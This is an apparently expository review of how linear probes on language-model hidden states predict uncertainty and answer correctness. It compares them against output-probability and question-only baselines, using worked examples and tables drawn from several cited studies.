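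Ahdritz and colleagues use a second method, which needs no training, to show that the small model's output can contain more information than its entropy does. The method takes the small model's most likely next tokens for a prompt such as "Vänern is the largest lake in" and completes the prompt with each one. It then puts each completed sentence before the original prompt as a hint, as if it came from a separate document, and runs the model again. If the question has one answer, the model should tend to copy the hint, and its entropy should drop. If many continuations are possible, the hint should matter less. The score is the lowest entropy over all the hints.

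For LLaMA 7B and 65B, this method reached an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for plain entropy on the same tokens. It failed on Pythia, which repeated the hint whatever the prompt, and it scored only 0.56 on LLaMA when the researchers left out the marker between documents. The method scores well below the probe, but for LLaMA it is a stronger output baseline than either form of the threshold.

### Cues from more than one token

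Balancing by preceding token does not balance longer patterns. Suppose "of" precedes 200 confident and 200 unsure cases, but the word before it is "University" in 150 of the confident cases and only 50 of the unsure ones. The initial embedding of "of" cannot distinguish the two groups, but a predictor that uses both words can be right 75% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that their probes might depend on two-token patterns like this.

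After the first transformer layer, a hidden state can already reflect every earlier token in the prompt, so Ahdritz and colleagues treat a probe on layer 1 as a loose upper bound on what shallow rules about tokens could achieve. They tested this on the Pythia pair and show the result as a plot. They write that probes at layer 1 "already contain enough information on different types of uncertainties", though probes on the middle layers did best.

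This finding is probably the hardest in the study to reconcile with the claim that the model represents its own uncertainty. Probes on later layers may use something deeper, but if layer 1 is nearly enough, they could be almost as accurate without it. In the logic experiment by Villuri and colleagues, by contrast, probes on the early layers did poorly. Li and Subramani (2025) give a further reason to suspect token cues at layer 1. They trained classifiers on the hidden states of 25 models, including Pythia, and found that information about which word is present is concentrated in the early layers, in a form that a linear classifier can extract.

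The layer-1 score estimates what shallow rules can do, but doesn't strictly bound it in either direction. The score could be too high if the first layer already computes something more useful than token patterns, or too low if a linear probe misses patterns that a classifier built for short word sequences would find. Training such a classifier on the last few tokens would have taken little compute and tested this concern directly.

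Ahdritz and colleagues repeated their test with a small Pythia model saved after 9,000 of its 143,000 training steps. The linear probe scored 0.91 on Wikipedia, compared with 0.86 on the last layer of the finished model. They suggest that the task is easier because a weaker small model is unsure about more tokens that are obviously knowable. This is plausible, since the small model's entropy determines which tokens enter the test. But the result is also consistent with the probe needing only simple features of the text, which a model learns early in training.

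### Transfer to code and other text

To check whether the probes had learned patterns specific to Wikipedia, the researchers tested them, without further training, on code, proceedings of the European Parliament in several languages, and posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They filtered the tokens from these texts in the same way. The columns give AUROCs for the linear probe and the entropy threshold.

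| Test text | LLaMA 7B, 65B: probe | LLaMA 7B, 65B: threshold | Pythia 1.4B, 12B: probe | Pythia 1.4B, 12B: threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Code | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| European Parliament | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Stack Exchange | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Ahdritz and colleagues write that the classifiers perform "nearly as well" on these texts. That is fair for Stack Exchange but overstates the results for code, where the share of pairs that the LLaMA probe ranked wrongly rose from 7% to 21%. The choice of layer also matters more on these texts. On parliamentary text, the LLaMA probe scored 0.81 at the middle layer and 0.69 at the last, while on code the Pythia probe did better at the last layer (0.75) than at the middle one (0.67).

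These scores do rule out some explanations. Many new Wikipedia articles follow templates, such as the one for Yemeni sub-districts, which gives the population according to the 2004 census. A probe that had only learned such templates would score about 0.5 on code. The transfer test can also expose a difference that doesn't show up in the Wikipedia score. The probe on the partly trained Pythia model did well on Wikipedia but scored only 0.57 on code and 0.69 on Stack Exchange, compared with 0.75 and 0.80 for the last layer of the finished model.

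A probe that transfers to new kinds of text may still rely on shallow cues, because some of these cues work in many kinds of text. Code, speeches and forum posts all contain names split into several tokens, phrases repeated from a few lines earlier, and brackets or quotation marks that have to close. A large model can often predict the next token easily in these cases, and a probe could learn to recognise them from the surface of the text. The missing comparison is a shallow baseline tested on the same transfer. If a probe on layer 1, or a classifier on the last few tokens, also scored about 0.8 on code after training on Wikipedia, the transfer results would be much weaker evidence against shallow cues.

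In their post, Ahdritz and colleagues say they first thought the probes might just be exploiting the models' rich general representation of language. The transfer results led them to suspect that the models encode epistemic uncertainty directly, but they say they are "not sure what's going on here."

### Predicting entropy on unbalanced data

The probe's advantage looks much smaller in the regression experiment, where the target was the large model's entropy. Ahdritz and colleagues kept the band from 2 to 3 bits but dropped the gap and the balanced classes. For LLaMA 7B and 65B, the linear probe had a mean squared error of 0.37, compared with 0.39 for using the small model's entropy as the prediction. The nonlinear probe's error was 0.29.

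A slightly better baseline could easily erase the linear probe's lead of 0.02. The probe was trained on the large model's entropies, while the baseline copies the small model's entropy without any fitting. Mean squared error is the variance of the errors plus the square of their average, so if the two models' entropies differ by 0.14 bits on average, correcting for that constant would lower the baseline's error by about 0.02 and produce a tie. An average difference of that size is quite possible, because a large model is usually more confident than a small one.

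The regressions also missed most of the tokens that matter, those with low entropy. The researchers flagged a token if its predicted entropy was below 1 bit. 69% of the linear probe's flags were correct, but it found only 2% of the tokens it should have flagged. For the nonlinear probe, the figures were 70% and 14%. The researchers then gave rare low-entropy tokens more weight in training and penalised predictions that were too low. With these changes, the linear probe found 26% of the tokens it should have flagged, but only 38% of its flags were correct and its squared error rose to 0.51, worse than copying.

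Low-entropy tokens are rare in this band, and a regression trained on squared error predicts averages, so few of its predictions fall below 1 bit even when it ranks the tokens well. These results don't contradict the AUROC of 0.93, but they show that a class-balanced test can hide how poorly a probe would work as a detector. On the balanced test, the linear probe was 85% accurate. If it is right about 85% of each class, and only 100 tokens in 2,000 are confident cases, it would flag 85 of those and 285 of the 1,900 others, so only 23% of its flags would be right. Ahdritz and colleagues say in their post that the probes still miss too many cases on realistic, unbalanced text to be practical.

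### A later test of token-level probes

In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) examined a closely related shortcut in linear probes that predicted the model's loss on each token, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Carmichael adjusted for the model's confidence statistically instead of restricting the data to a band. In GPT-2, the rank correlation between probe score and loss was 0.514. It fell to 0.289 after adjusting for the highest token probability and the length of the hidden-state vector, and to 0.211 after also adjusting for entropy. Across 14 models, adjusting for confidence and vector length removed 60.3% of the correlation on average. These results support Ahdritz and colleagues' decision to control for entropy before interpreting a probe's score.

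The results for Pythia are harder to reconcile. Carmichael found that the adjusted correlation was only about 0.10 in Pythia 1.4B, too low to distinguish from noise, but persisted in Pythia 1B. Ahdritz and colleagues report a probe score of 0.87 for their small model, which they name as Pythia 1.4B. However, they say it has 16 layers, which matches Pythia 1B, while the 1.4B model has 24, so they may have probed the 1B model instead. Both results could also hold for the same model, because the two targets differ enough. If a small model splits its probability equally among four names, its loss is 2 bits whichever name is correct, and the same is true for four equally good adjectives. A probe could separate the names from the adjectives perfectly without helping to predict the loss.

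## Baselines from the model's output probabilities

The entropy threshold of Ahdritz and colleagues scores one token at a time. Correctness is a property of a whole answer, so an output baseline for correctness must combine the probabilities of several tokens, or several sampled answers, into one number. There are many ways to do this, and a poor choice can make a mediocre probe look good by comparison.

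### The usual scores, with a worked example

Suppose someone asks a model who painted *The Night Watch*, and it replies "It was painted by Rembrandt" in six tokens: "It", "was", "painted", "by", "Rem" and "brandt". At the first position, the model splits its probability equally between "It" and "The". At the fifth, it gives 0.5 to "Rem" and 0.25 each to the first tokens of "Vermeer" and "Hals". It gives each of the other four tokens a probability of 1.

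The researcher then shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is correct. The model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". When asked for its confidence out of 100, it writes 85. The researcher also samples ten new answers, of which six name Rembrandt, two name Vermeer and two name Hals. In the table, pₜ is the probability of the token the model wrote at position t, and T is the number of tokens.

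| Score | Formula | Example | Extra forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy at the first token | −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ at "It" | 1 bit | 0 |
| Entropy at the first token with content | the same at "Rem" | 1.5 bits | 0 |
| Mean token log-probability | (1/T) Σ log₂ pₜ | −0.33 | 0 |
| Minimum token log-probability | minₜ log₂ pₜ | −1 | 0 |
| Length-normalised likelihood | (p₁ × … × p_T)^(1/T) | 0.79 | 0 |
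| Probability of the answer tokens | product of pₜ over "Rem" and "brandt" | 0.5 | 0 |
| Yes/no judgement, or P(True) | P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)) | 0.75 | 1 |
| Stated confidence | the number the model writes | 0.85 | 1 per token written |
| Agreement among samples | share of samples that match the answer | 0.6 | about 60 |
| Semantic entropy | −Σ q log₂ q over groups with the same meaning, where q is a group's share of the samples | 1.37 bits | about 60, plus the grouping |

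The scores that take no extra compute use probabilities the model produced while writing the answer. Sampling takes a lot of compute because every token needs a forward pass, although papers often count a whole generated answer as one forward pass. Grouping the samples by meaning adds more. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) had another model judge whether the answers in each pair of ten samples implied each other, which takes up to 90 checks per question. Without grouping, different wordings of the same answer count as disagreement. If two of the six samples that name Rembrandt said "Rembrandt van Rijn" and the researcher compared exact strings, agreement would fall to 0.4 and the entropy would rise to 1.92 bits.

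Mean log-probability, length-normalised likelihood and perplexity are effectively one baseline under AUROC, which depends only on how scores rank the answers. Length-normalised likelihood is 2 raised to the power of the mean log-probability, so both give the same ranking. Perplexity is the reciprocal of that likelihood, so it reverses the ranking. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) negates perplexity so that higher scores predict correct answers.

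### Which tokens to read

In the example, the entropy at "It" reflects a choice between two ways to start a sentence and tells us nothing about the painter. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows* (2026), avoid this by skipping spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" until they reach a token with content. They keep the K = 100 most likely tokens there, rescale their probabilities to sum to 1, and compute

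first-token confidence = 1 − H / log K

This gives 1 − 1.5 / 6.64, or about 0.77, for "Rem". The score can still be misleading when candidate answers share a first token. For example, a model that splits its probability between two people called William may give "William" a probability near 1 and be uncertain only about the surname.

Averaging log-probabilities over the whole answer dilutes the uncertainty in the tokens that determine whether it is correct. If the model had repeated the painting's title, making the answer ten tokens long, the mean log-probability would have risen from −0.33 to −0.2, though its uncertainty about the painter would have been the same. The minimum log-probability isn't diluted, but it may come from a filler word. In the example, "It" ties with "Rem" for the lowest value.

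Scoring only the answer tokens solves both problems, but it requires finding those tokens first. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) takes the highest and lowest logit among the exact answer tokens and compares these scores with a probe on the last of those tokens. It also uses the tokens' probabilities, which are safer because adding 5 to every logit raises both logit scores by 5 without changing any probability.

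Computing a baseline over too much text can make it substantially worse. On competition mathematics problems, Obeso and colleagues used the highest token entropy in the whole worked solution and got an AUROC of 0.69 for a 70-billion-parameter model. Semantic entropy, computed over final answers that another model extracted from ten samples, scored 0.79 on the same problems. Some of that gain must come from the additional samples, but high entropy over wording in the middle of a solution is also weak evidence about whether the final answer is correct.

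Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, combine the mean and maximum token entropy instead of choosing one. They first collect token entropies from answers known to be right. F₀(x) is the share of those entropies at or below x, and the score is

√(F₀(mean entropy) × F₀(maximum entropy))

In tests of ten models on eight question-answering datasets, this score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that sample several answers. However, the maximum tends to grow with the number of tokens, so answer length may explain some of the score's success.

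A baseline can also fail because it ignores which answer the model favours. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, the prompt contains a medical question and a proposed answer, and the model replies "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer is correct. The entropy of its reply scored near or below chance, with an AUROC of 0.46 on one model. This is expected because a confident "No" has the same low entropy as a confident "Yes". P(True) distinguishes the two and had average AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.77. The probe's lead of 0.13 to 0.31 over entropy is therefore very weak evidence for the probe.

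### Temperature and instruction tuning

The temperature τ divides every logit before the softmax, and values below 1 concentrate probability on the top tokens. This can change which of two answers looks more uncertain. A distribution that puts 0.5 on each of two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit at any temperature. One that puts 0.9 on one token and 0.001 on each of 100 others at τ = 1 has an entropy of 1.13 bits, which falls below 0.01 bits at τ = 0.5. Temperature doesn't change how P(True) ranks answers, because it only rescales the gap between two logits. For the other scores, τ = 1 is a sensible default even if the model generated its answer at a lower temperature.

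Temperature affects sampling-based scores differently. Close to zero, nearly all samples agree, so the score can't separate right answers from wrong ones, and at very high temperatures the model garbles even well-known facts. Gabriel and Wang drew ten samples at 0.7 for every model and dataset, and they describe the results as untuned. The medical study drew only three samples, so agreement could take only four values (0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1) and many answers tied.

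Instruction tuning, which further trains a model to follow requests, also changes next-token probabilities for reasons unrelated to what the model knows. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) left out tuned models for this reason in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. But they note that small untuned models may be unable to answer questions about a text at all. Token probabilities may therefore be the stronger baseline for an untuned model and P(True) for a tuned one, and it's best to run both.

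P(True) depends on the prompt too. Obeso and colleagues tried many prompts before settling on a follow-up question about a whole sentence of the model's answer. Asking about a single name or date worked significantly worse.

### Fitting a classifier to the scores

To learn from the same labels as the probe, a baseline needs a classifier fitted to its scores. For a single score s, the usual classifier is σ(a × s + b). Fitting it changes the predicted probabilities and the best threshold. Because the function is monotonic in s, the ranking of the answers and the AUROC stay the same unless a is negative. A negative a reverses the ranking, which would turn an AUROC of 0.46 into 0.54.

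The medical study applied this kind of fit, known as Platt scaling, to its probes' scores. This reduced the calibration error, which is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of right answers, from 0.341 to 0.135, but it did not make the probes better at ranking answers.

A classifier that combines two or more scores can rank answers differently from one score alone. Suppose answer A has a mean log-probability of −0.2 and a minimum of −2, while answer B has −0.4 and −1. A ranks higher on the mean alone. If the classifier gives both scores equal weight, A totals −2.2 and B totals −1.4, so B ranks higher.

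Combining several log-probability statistics can make a baseline much stronger. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared 22 detectors of false answers. On 500 questions and responses from the HaluBench dataset, the mean log-probability from a 70-billion-parameter model had an AUROC of 0.56. A logistic classifier on the mean, minimum, variance, slope and entropy of the log-probabilities reached 0.76, and a linear probe based on Azaria and Mitchell's design reached 0.91. The stronger baseline reduces the probe's lead from 0.35 to 0.15.

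The 0.76 is harder to interpret. A control that compared only texts scored 0.77 on the same data, so the classifier may have picked up a difference visible in the wording. The dataset also supplied the responses and their labels, so the model was probably scoring text it had not written. In that case, its token probabilities measure how predictable someone else's answer was, which is a poor substitute for its own confidence. On RAGTruth, a dataset of answers based on retrieved documents, both baselines scored 0.52 and the probe scored 0.46.

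### How a probe can recover the output

A probe on the last hidden state h may only be approximating the model's output, and P(True) shows how easily that can happen. Writing z for the logits and dividing the formula in the table through by P(Yes) gives

P(True) = σ(z_Yes − z_No)

Each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with a vector of weights u for each token. It follows that

P(True) = σ((u_Yes − u_No) · h)

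This has the same form as a linear probe, except that the weights come from the model's output layer instead of from training on correctness labels. Most models rescale h just before the output layer, so the match isn't exact. A probe on the last layer at the same position could learn to copy P(True), so if it does slightly better, the only difference may be slightly better weights.

The log-probability of a whole answer is harder to recover, because each token's probability comes from the hidden state before it, and a typical probe uses only one position. Wang and colleagues tested whether a later hidden state retains this information. For six untuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, they fitted a regularised linear regression from hidden states to length-normalised log-probability on ordinary sentences, then tested it on sentences from three grammar benchmarks. The regression explained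 51% to 68% of the variance from the last token alone, and 55% to 73% when it predicted the running value at every token.

A probe can therefore use a good part of the text's log-probability without seeing an output, but it may not do so. Wang and colleagues also trained probes to tell grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and the rank correlation between probe score and log-probability was only 0.09 to 0.47. Adding log-probability to the probes' inputs did not consistently improve their performance. The probes seem to have already captured whatever was useful in the log-probability, along with a good deal of other information. The study concerned grammar in given sentences, so a probe for answer correctness could rely on log-probability much more or much less.

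### Comparisons on short answers

On short factual answers, output baselines that need little compute are hard to beat. Gabriel and Wang tested three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets, PopQA and TriviaQA. Another model judged whether the answers were correct. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the three models.

| Score | PopQA | TriviaQA | Answers generated per question |
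|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 1 |
| Agreement by meaning | 0.839 | 0.748 | 11 |
| Agreement by exact string | 0.834 | 0.748 | 11 |
| Stated confidence | 0.705 | 0.695 | 1 |

First-token confidence beat agreement by meaning in all six combinations of model and dataset, though the difference was statistically significant in only three. The two scores had an average correlation of 0.67, and combining them raised the AUROC by 0.021 over first-token confidence alone. This makes sense if sampling mostly estimates uncertainty already visible when the model starts its answer. In the Rembrandt example, the first token with content has an entropy of 1.5 bits, and ten samples gave an estimate of 1.37 bits.

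Gabriel and Wang did not test a probe, P(True) or the likelihood of the whole answer. But their results mean that a probe study can't assume sampling is the strongest output baseline just because it takes the most compute.

Obeso and colleagues compared a probe with token entropy on TriviaQA. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the probe scored 0.918 and token entropy scored 0.938. Gabriel and Wang used the same model and got only 0.794 from first-token confidence. A likely reason for the difference between the studies is that Obeso and colleagues sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions whose answers were all right or all wrong. This removes the questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, which are the hardest to classify, so it probably inflated the TriviaQA scores of both the probe and token entropy.

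Probes and P(True) also scored close to each other in the medical study. The probes beat P(True) by 0.05 and 0.04 on the two smaller models, came within 0.01 of it on a model with 7 billion parameters and tied with it on one with 8 billion. When the researchers rewrote the exam questions as clinical notes or casual messages, P(True) lost an average of 0.063 on the two larger models, compared with 0.095 for the probe. The probe takes slightly less compute to run, but on those models there is little evidence that it extracts any information that P(True) doesn't.

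Some much larger gaps are due more to the benchmark than to the probe. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports an AUROC of at least 0.997 for probes on the question-answering part of HaluEval, a benchmark of correct and invented answers, where the sampling baselines were at chance. Benchmarks of this kind supply the answers, so if a question appears once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one, samples drawn from the question alone give both the same score, and the AUROC must be 0.5. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also found that a simple comparison of the texts scores 0.98 on HaluEval. The near-perfect probe result therefore can't show that hidden states contain better information about the model's uncertainty than its output does.

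### Comparisons on long answers

The evidence for probes is stronger when answers run to several paragraphs. Obeso and colleagues asked models questions that call for many names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, marked each of these entities as supported or not. A linear probe scored every token from a hidden state about 95% of the way through the model, and an entity's score was the highest among its tokens. The entropy and perplexity baselines also used the highest token value. For semantic entropy, the researchers cut the text just before the entity, sampled ten continuations and grouped them by meaning.

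They trained a second kind of probe that adds small adjustments, called LoRA adapters, to the model's earlier layers. This changes the language model itself, so it is closer to fine-tuning. The table gives AUROCs for Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, next to the best of the three output baselines in each case.

| Test | Model | Best output baseline | Linear probe | Probe with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
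| Long factual answers | 8B | 0.760 (perplexity) | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| Long factual answers | 70B | 0.714 (semantic entropy) | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 8B | 0.665 (entropy) | 0.856 | 0.896 |
| Long medical answers | 70B | 0.647 (entropy) | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Trivia | 8B | 0.938 (entropy) | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| Trivia | 70B | 0.842 (entropy) | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics | 8B | 0.852 (semantic entropy) | 0.845 | 0.885 |
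| Mathematics | 70B | 0.793 (semantic entropy) | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The paper's main comparison, 0.90 against 0.71 for semantic entropy, uses the LoRA version. With the model fixed, the score is 0.87, still clearly better than semantic entropy. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of real entities, the linear probe also found 65% of the invented entities in the 70B model's factual answers, compared with 39% for semantic entropy. The mathematics result is also impressive because the probes had no training on mathematics.

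The margin is wider on long answers partly because they involve more aleatoric uncertainty than trivia questions, which have one right answer. After "She has published in", for example, a model may split its probability among eight journals, so semantic entropy is high even though any of them would be correct.

That can't be the full explanation, because the models' own yes/no judgements also got worse, even though the question of whether a sentence contains an error has only one right reply. Their AUROC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia but only 0.58 to 0.68 on sentences from long answers. Fine-tuning the models to make this judgement helped only slightly. This is probably the study's best evidence that probes can use information that is hard to get from the output.

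The labels may also give the probes an advantage. Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as invented if the annotating model could not verify it, and in a test on paraphrased Wikipedia passages, this wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered entities. The main probes were trained on about 25,000 annotated answers, so they could have learned which entities the annotating model tends to reject, such as obscure ones. Entropy and perplexity are not trained, so they could not. The probes did about equally well on dates, people, organisations and other types of entity, so recognising the type is not enough to explain their scores. They might still be recognising obscure entities, since obscurity varies within every type. A classifier trained on the same labels, with several output scores as inputs, would have been a fairer baseline.

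The probes also transferred well between models. A LoRA probe trained on one model typically came within 0.02 to 0.04 of its usual AUROC when it scored another model's answers. Any competent model that reads the text must therefore have access to much of what the probe detects. This supports the detector claim but weakens the self-knowledge claim.

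## Baselines from the question alone

A question baseline uses only a question's text, or facts about the question such as its topic, to predict whether a language model will answer it correctly. Researchers run the model to label the training questions, and the baseline then scores new questions without it. The baseline can learn that the model is bad at chemistry, but it has no access to what the model computes for a particular question. If it predicts correctness as well as a probe does, that undermines the claim that the probe detects the model's knowledge of whether it will be right.

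### From question length to sentence embeddings

The simplest question baselines use a single property of the question. A length baseline fits a logistic classifier to the number of tokens. A topic or question-type baseline scores each question by the share of training questions in its group that the model answered correctly. Type matters because guessing works half the time on a yes/no question and almost never on an open one. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, found that Llama 3 8B correctly answered 73% of the yes/no questions in the Mintaka dataset, but only 40% of the questions that asked for a number.

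A common measure of popularity is the number of views of the Wikipedia article about the person or thing in the question. Difficulty can be measured by an annotator's rating or by how other models did on the same question. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 791,060 facts drawn from Arabic Wikipedia, and counted a fact as unknown to a model if fewer than a quarter of the model's eight sampled answers were right. When one model did not know a fact, a model from another family did not know it either in 76% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair. But most of these facts were unknown to every model, so predicting one model's ignorance from another's was only 4 to 22 percentage points better than marking every fact as unknown.

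TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) turns the question's wording into numbers. Each word gets

weight = count in the question × ln(N / n)

where N is the number of training questions and n is the number that contain the word. In a set of 1,000 questions, a word that appears in 800 of them gets a weight of ln(1.25), or 0.22, and a word that appears in 10 gets ln(100), or 4.6. A logistic classifier then learns a coefficient for every word. It might learn that "treaty" predicts right answers and "isotope" predicts wrong ones, but it has no coefficient for a name that first appears in the test set. With only a few hundred training questions, that will be true of most names.

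A sentence embedding reduces this problem. A separate model converts the whole question into one vector, so a question with a new name can still have a vector close to those of training questions with similar names. These models range from Sentence-BERT, with 22.7 million parameters, to embedding models with 8 billion. The large ones probably contain information about which people and places are famous. This makes them stronger baselines, but a probe that one of them matches may still be relying on something fairly sophisticated.

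### A baseline that is always 0.5

The initial-embedding baseline of Ahdritz and colleagues was informative because the token just before the prediction varied from case to case. In question answering, that token is often the same for every question, because chat templates end each prompt with the same marker to open the model's turn, and many probes use the hidden state at that position. In most current models, the initial embedding there is also the same for every question, so a classifier trained on it gives a constant score and has an AUROC of 0.5, even if the first word of each question reveals the label.

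Some older models, such as GPT-2, add a position vector to each token's initial embedding. In those models, the final marker's vector depends on the prompt's length, so the baseline becomes a crude test of how well length predicts the label.

Aijaz and colleagues made this mistake. They trained linear probes on 5,000 facts per model, half in Arabic and half in English, to tell facts the model knew (at least 75% of its sampled answers were right) from facts it never got right in eight attempts. The AUROC at the best layer was 0.953 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.923 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.890 for Gemma 4 31B. They write that their controls "rule out surface artifacts", and the first control they list is an AUROC of about 0.5 at layer 0. But according to an appendix, they applied the chat template and took the hidden state of the last prompt token. That token is the same for every question, so the layer-0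 probe had a constant input, as in another of their controls, and its AUROC would be about 0.5 even if the questions contained surface artifacts.

Their other controls do contain information. Question length alone scored at most 0.58 and popularity at most 0.60. Resampling the facts for the 31B model to match on length lowered the probe's score from 0.890 to 0.831. Length or popularity is therefore very unlikely to explain most of the probe's score. Popularity was unlikely to score well, though, because nearly all the facts were obscure. Even among the most popular tenth, at least 58% were unknown to every model tested. The researchers sorted the facts into 13 domains but report no baseline for domain or wording, the cues that a layer-0 control should have covered.

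Averaging the initial embeddings over the question's tokens repairs the baseline. For a question with n tokens and embeddings e₁ to eₙ, a linear probe on the average computes

w · (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n + b = (w · e₁ + … + w · eₙ) / n + b

Averaging the token embeddings gives a word-based baseline much like TF-IDF, because each token adds the same vector whatever its neighbours are. The average should leave out the template, whose embeddings are the same every time but make up a smaller share of the average when the question is longer. Including them mixes question length into the baseline. Counting the distinct input vectors is a quick way to catch the original mistake. If there is only one, the probe gets the same input for every question, and its AUROC will be 0.5 whatever the data.

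### How questions give away their labels

Dataset authors often write the questions for one label differently from those for the other. *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) reports a severe case. It tested whether a language model could predict, before looking anything up, that an assistant's memory contained a record the assistant must not use, such as a plan the user had cancelled. This label describes the memory, not the correctness of an answer, so a question's wording shouldn't predict it. But a TF-IDF classifier trained on the questions had an AUROC of 0.80 on a set of 84 questions and 0.92 on a set of 307.

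The reason was how the authors had built the items. The 84 questions fell into eight categories, such as "stable identity" and "selective forgetting", and in six of these every question had the same label. Ranking the questions by category alone gave an AUROC of 0.97. (That figure is slightly flattering, because it uses the same questions to work out the rates and to test them.)

When Mullick and Tüzün asked GPT-4.1 mini to predict the labels of the 84 questions without examples or access to the memory, it scored 0.48. Asking a capable model whether the questions give away their labels is therefore no substitute for training a classifier on the labels. They also rewrote 36 questions in a uniform style and balanced the labels within each type, after which TF-IDF scored 0.35 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.54). These changes may have removed the leak, but 12 positive cases are too few to rule out a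 moderate one. Their main result relies on asking the same question about different versions of the memory, so the wording cannot help predict the label.

Correctness labels can leak in the same way. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* uses 784 questions about well-known facts, obscure facts and events after the models' training data ended. Nearly every question about a recent event names a year, so features of the text identified those questions with 94% to 95% accuracy, compared with 98.2% for a probe. The paper compares each probe with the best of four question baselines, which use TF-IDF, numerical features of the text, those features plus the subject area, and all of these features plus the subject area and the annotator's category, which serves as a difficulty rating.

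The gain of 2.4 percentage points mentioned earlier came from comparing Qwen3 1.7B's probe with the best of these baselines at predicting correctness on all questions. On questions about events before the cutoff, the gain was 3.0 points. Both gains are within the noise and may be slightly inflated, because the probe's score is the best of 29 layers and the baseline's is the best of only four predictors.

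The hidden states were more useful for predicting whether the model would refuse to answer or give a wrong answer. On this task they added 7.4 points over TF-IDF, and 9.6 points when the comparison covered only questions about recent events, which were the only ones the model refused. The gain was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B but 2.2 for Llama 3.2 3B, which is within the noise.

This contrast makes sense because refusing, unlike being correct, depends only on the model. But the refusal result is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it seems. Nearly all of Qwen's refusals began with "As of my knowledge cutoff", and the probe did best at the last layer, just before the model generated its first token. The probe may have detected only that the next word would be "As". The obvious baseline is the probability of "As" as the first token, and none of the four question baselines can replace it.

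Results for correctness also vary with the model and dataset. On balanced samples from PopQA, hidden states added 24.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B but only 4.4 for Qwen3 1.7B. Model size doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3 4B gained only 5.8. Llama's hidden states may contain more information about whether it will answer correctly, or its errors may depend more on how famous the subject is. These results aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations, because with samples of at most 800 questions, TF-IDF would have missed most of the information in the names. A larger text-embedding baseline would help distinguish them, as would a probe on Llama's hidden states that predicts Qwen's errors.

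### When the questions change

Question baselines and probes that do well on one dataset may fail on another. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) compared the two on six models. Their baseline, which they call an assessor, used 3,072-dimensional embeddings of the question from OpenAI. Their probe used the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answered. They trained both on trivia questions from TriviaQA and tested them on questions about people's birth years, the countries cities are in, Olympic medals and grade-school mathematics (GSM8K). Each cell gives the baseline's AUROC, then the probe's.

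| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Medals | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.852 / 0.804 | 0.630 / 0.722 | 0.663 / 0.732 | 0.623 / 0.680 | 0.558 / 0.534 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.759 / 0.826 | 0.583 / 0.708 | 0.672 / 0.880 | 0.568 / 0.770 | 0.573 / 0.499 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.807 / 0.758 | 0.723 / 0.800 | 0.708 / 0.842 | 0.622 / 0.586 | 0.584 / 0.601 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 0.790 / 0.735 | 0.709 / 0.825 | 0.663 / 0.879 | 0.601 / 0.638 | 0.576 / 0.552 |
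| Mistral 7B | 0.846 / 0.796 | 0.673 / 0.760 | 0.710 / 0.880 | 0.638 / 0.645 | 0.559 / 0.579 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.789 / 0.734 | 0.623 / 0.680 | 0.682 / 0.840 | 0.626 / 0.670 | 0.598 / 0.578 |

On new TriviaQA questions, the text embeddings beat the probe by about 0.05 for every model except the largest. On birth years and cities, the probe did better every time, by as much as 0.22. On medals, the probe usually had a small lead, but it did worse than the embeddings for Qwen. Neither method predicted success on GSM8K much better than chance.

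Someone who needs a detector for a fixed kind of trivia question might therefore do better with a text classifier, which doesn't need access to the model's hidden states. If the questions are likely to change, the probe looks like the better choice, at least for factual questions.

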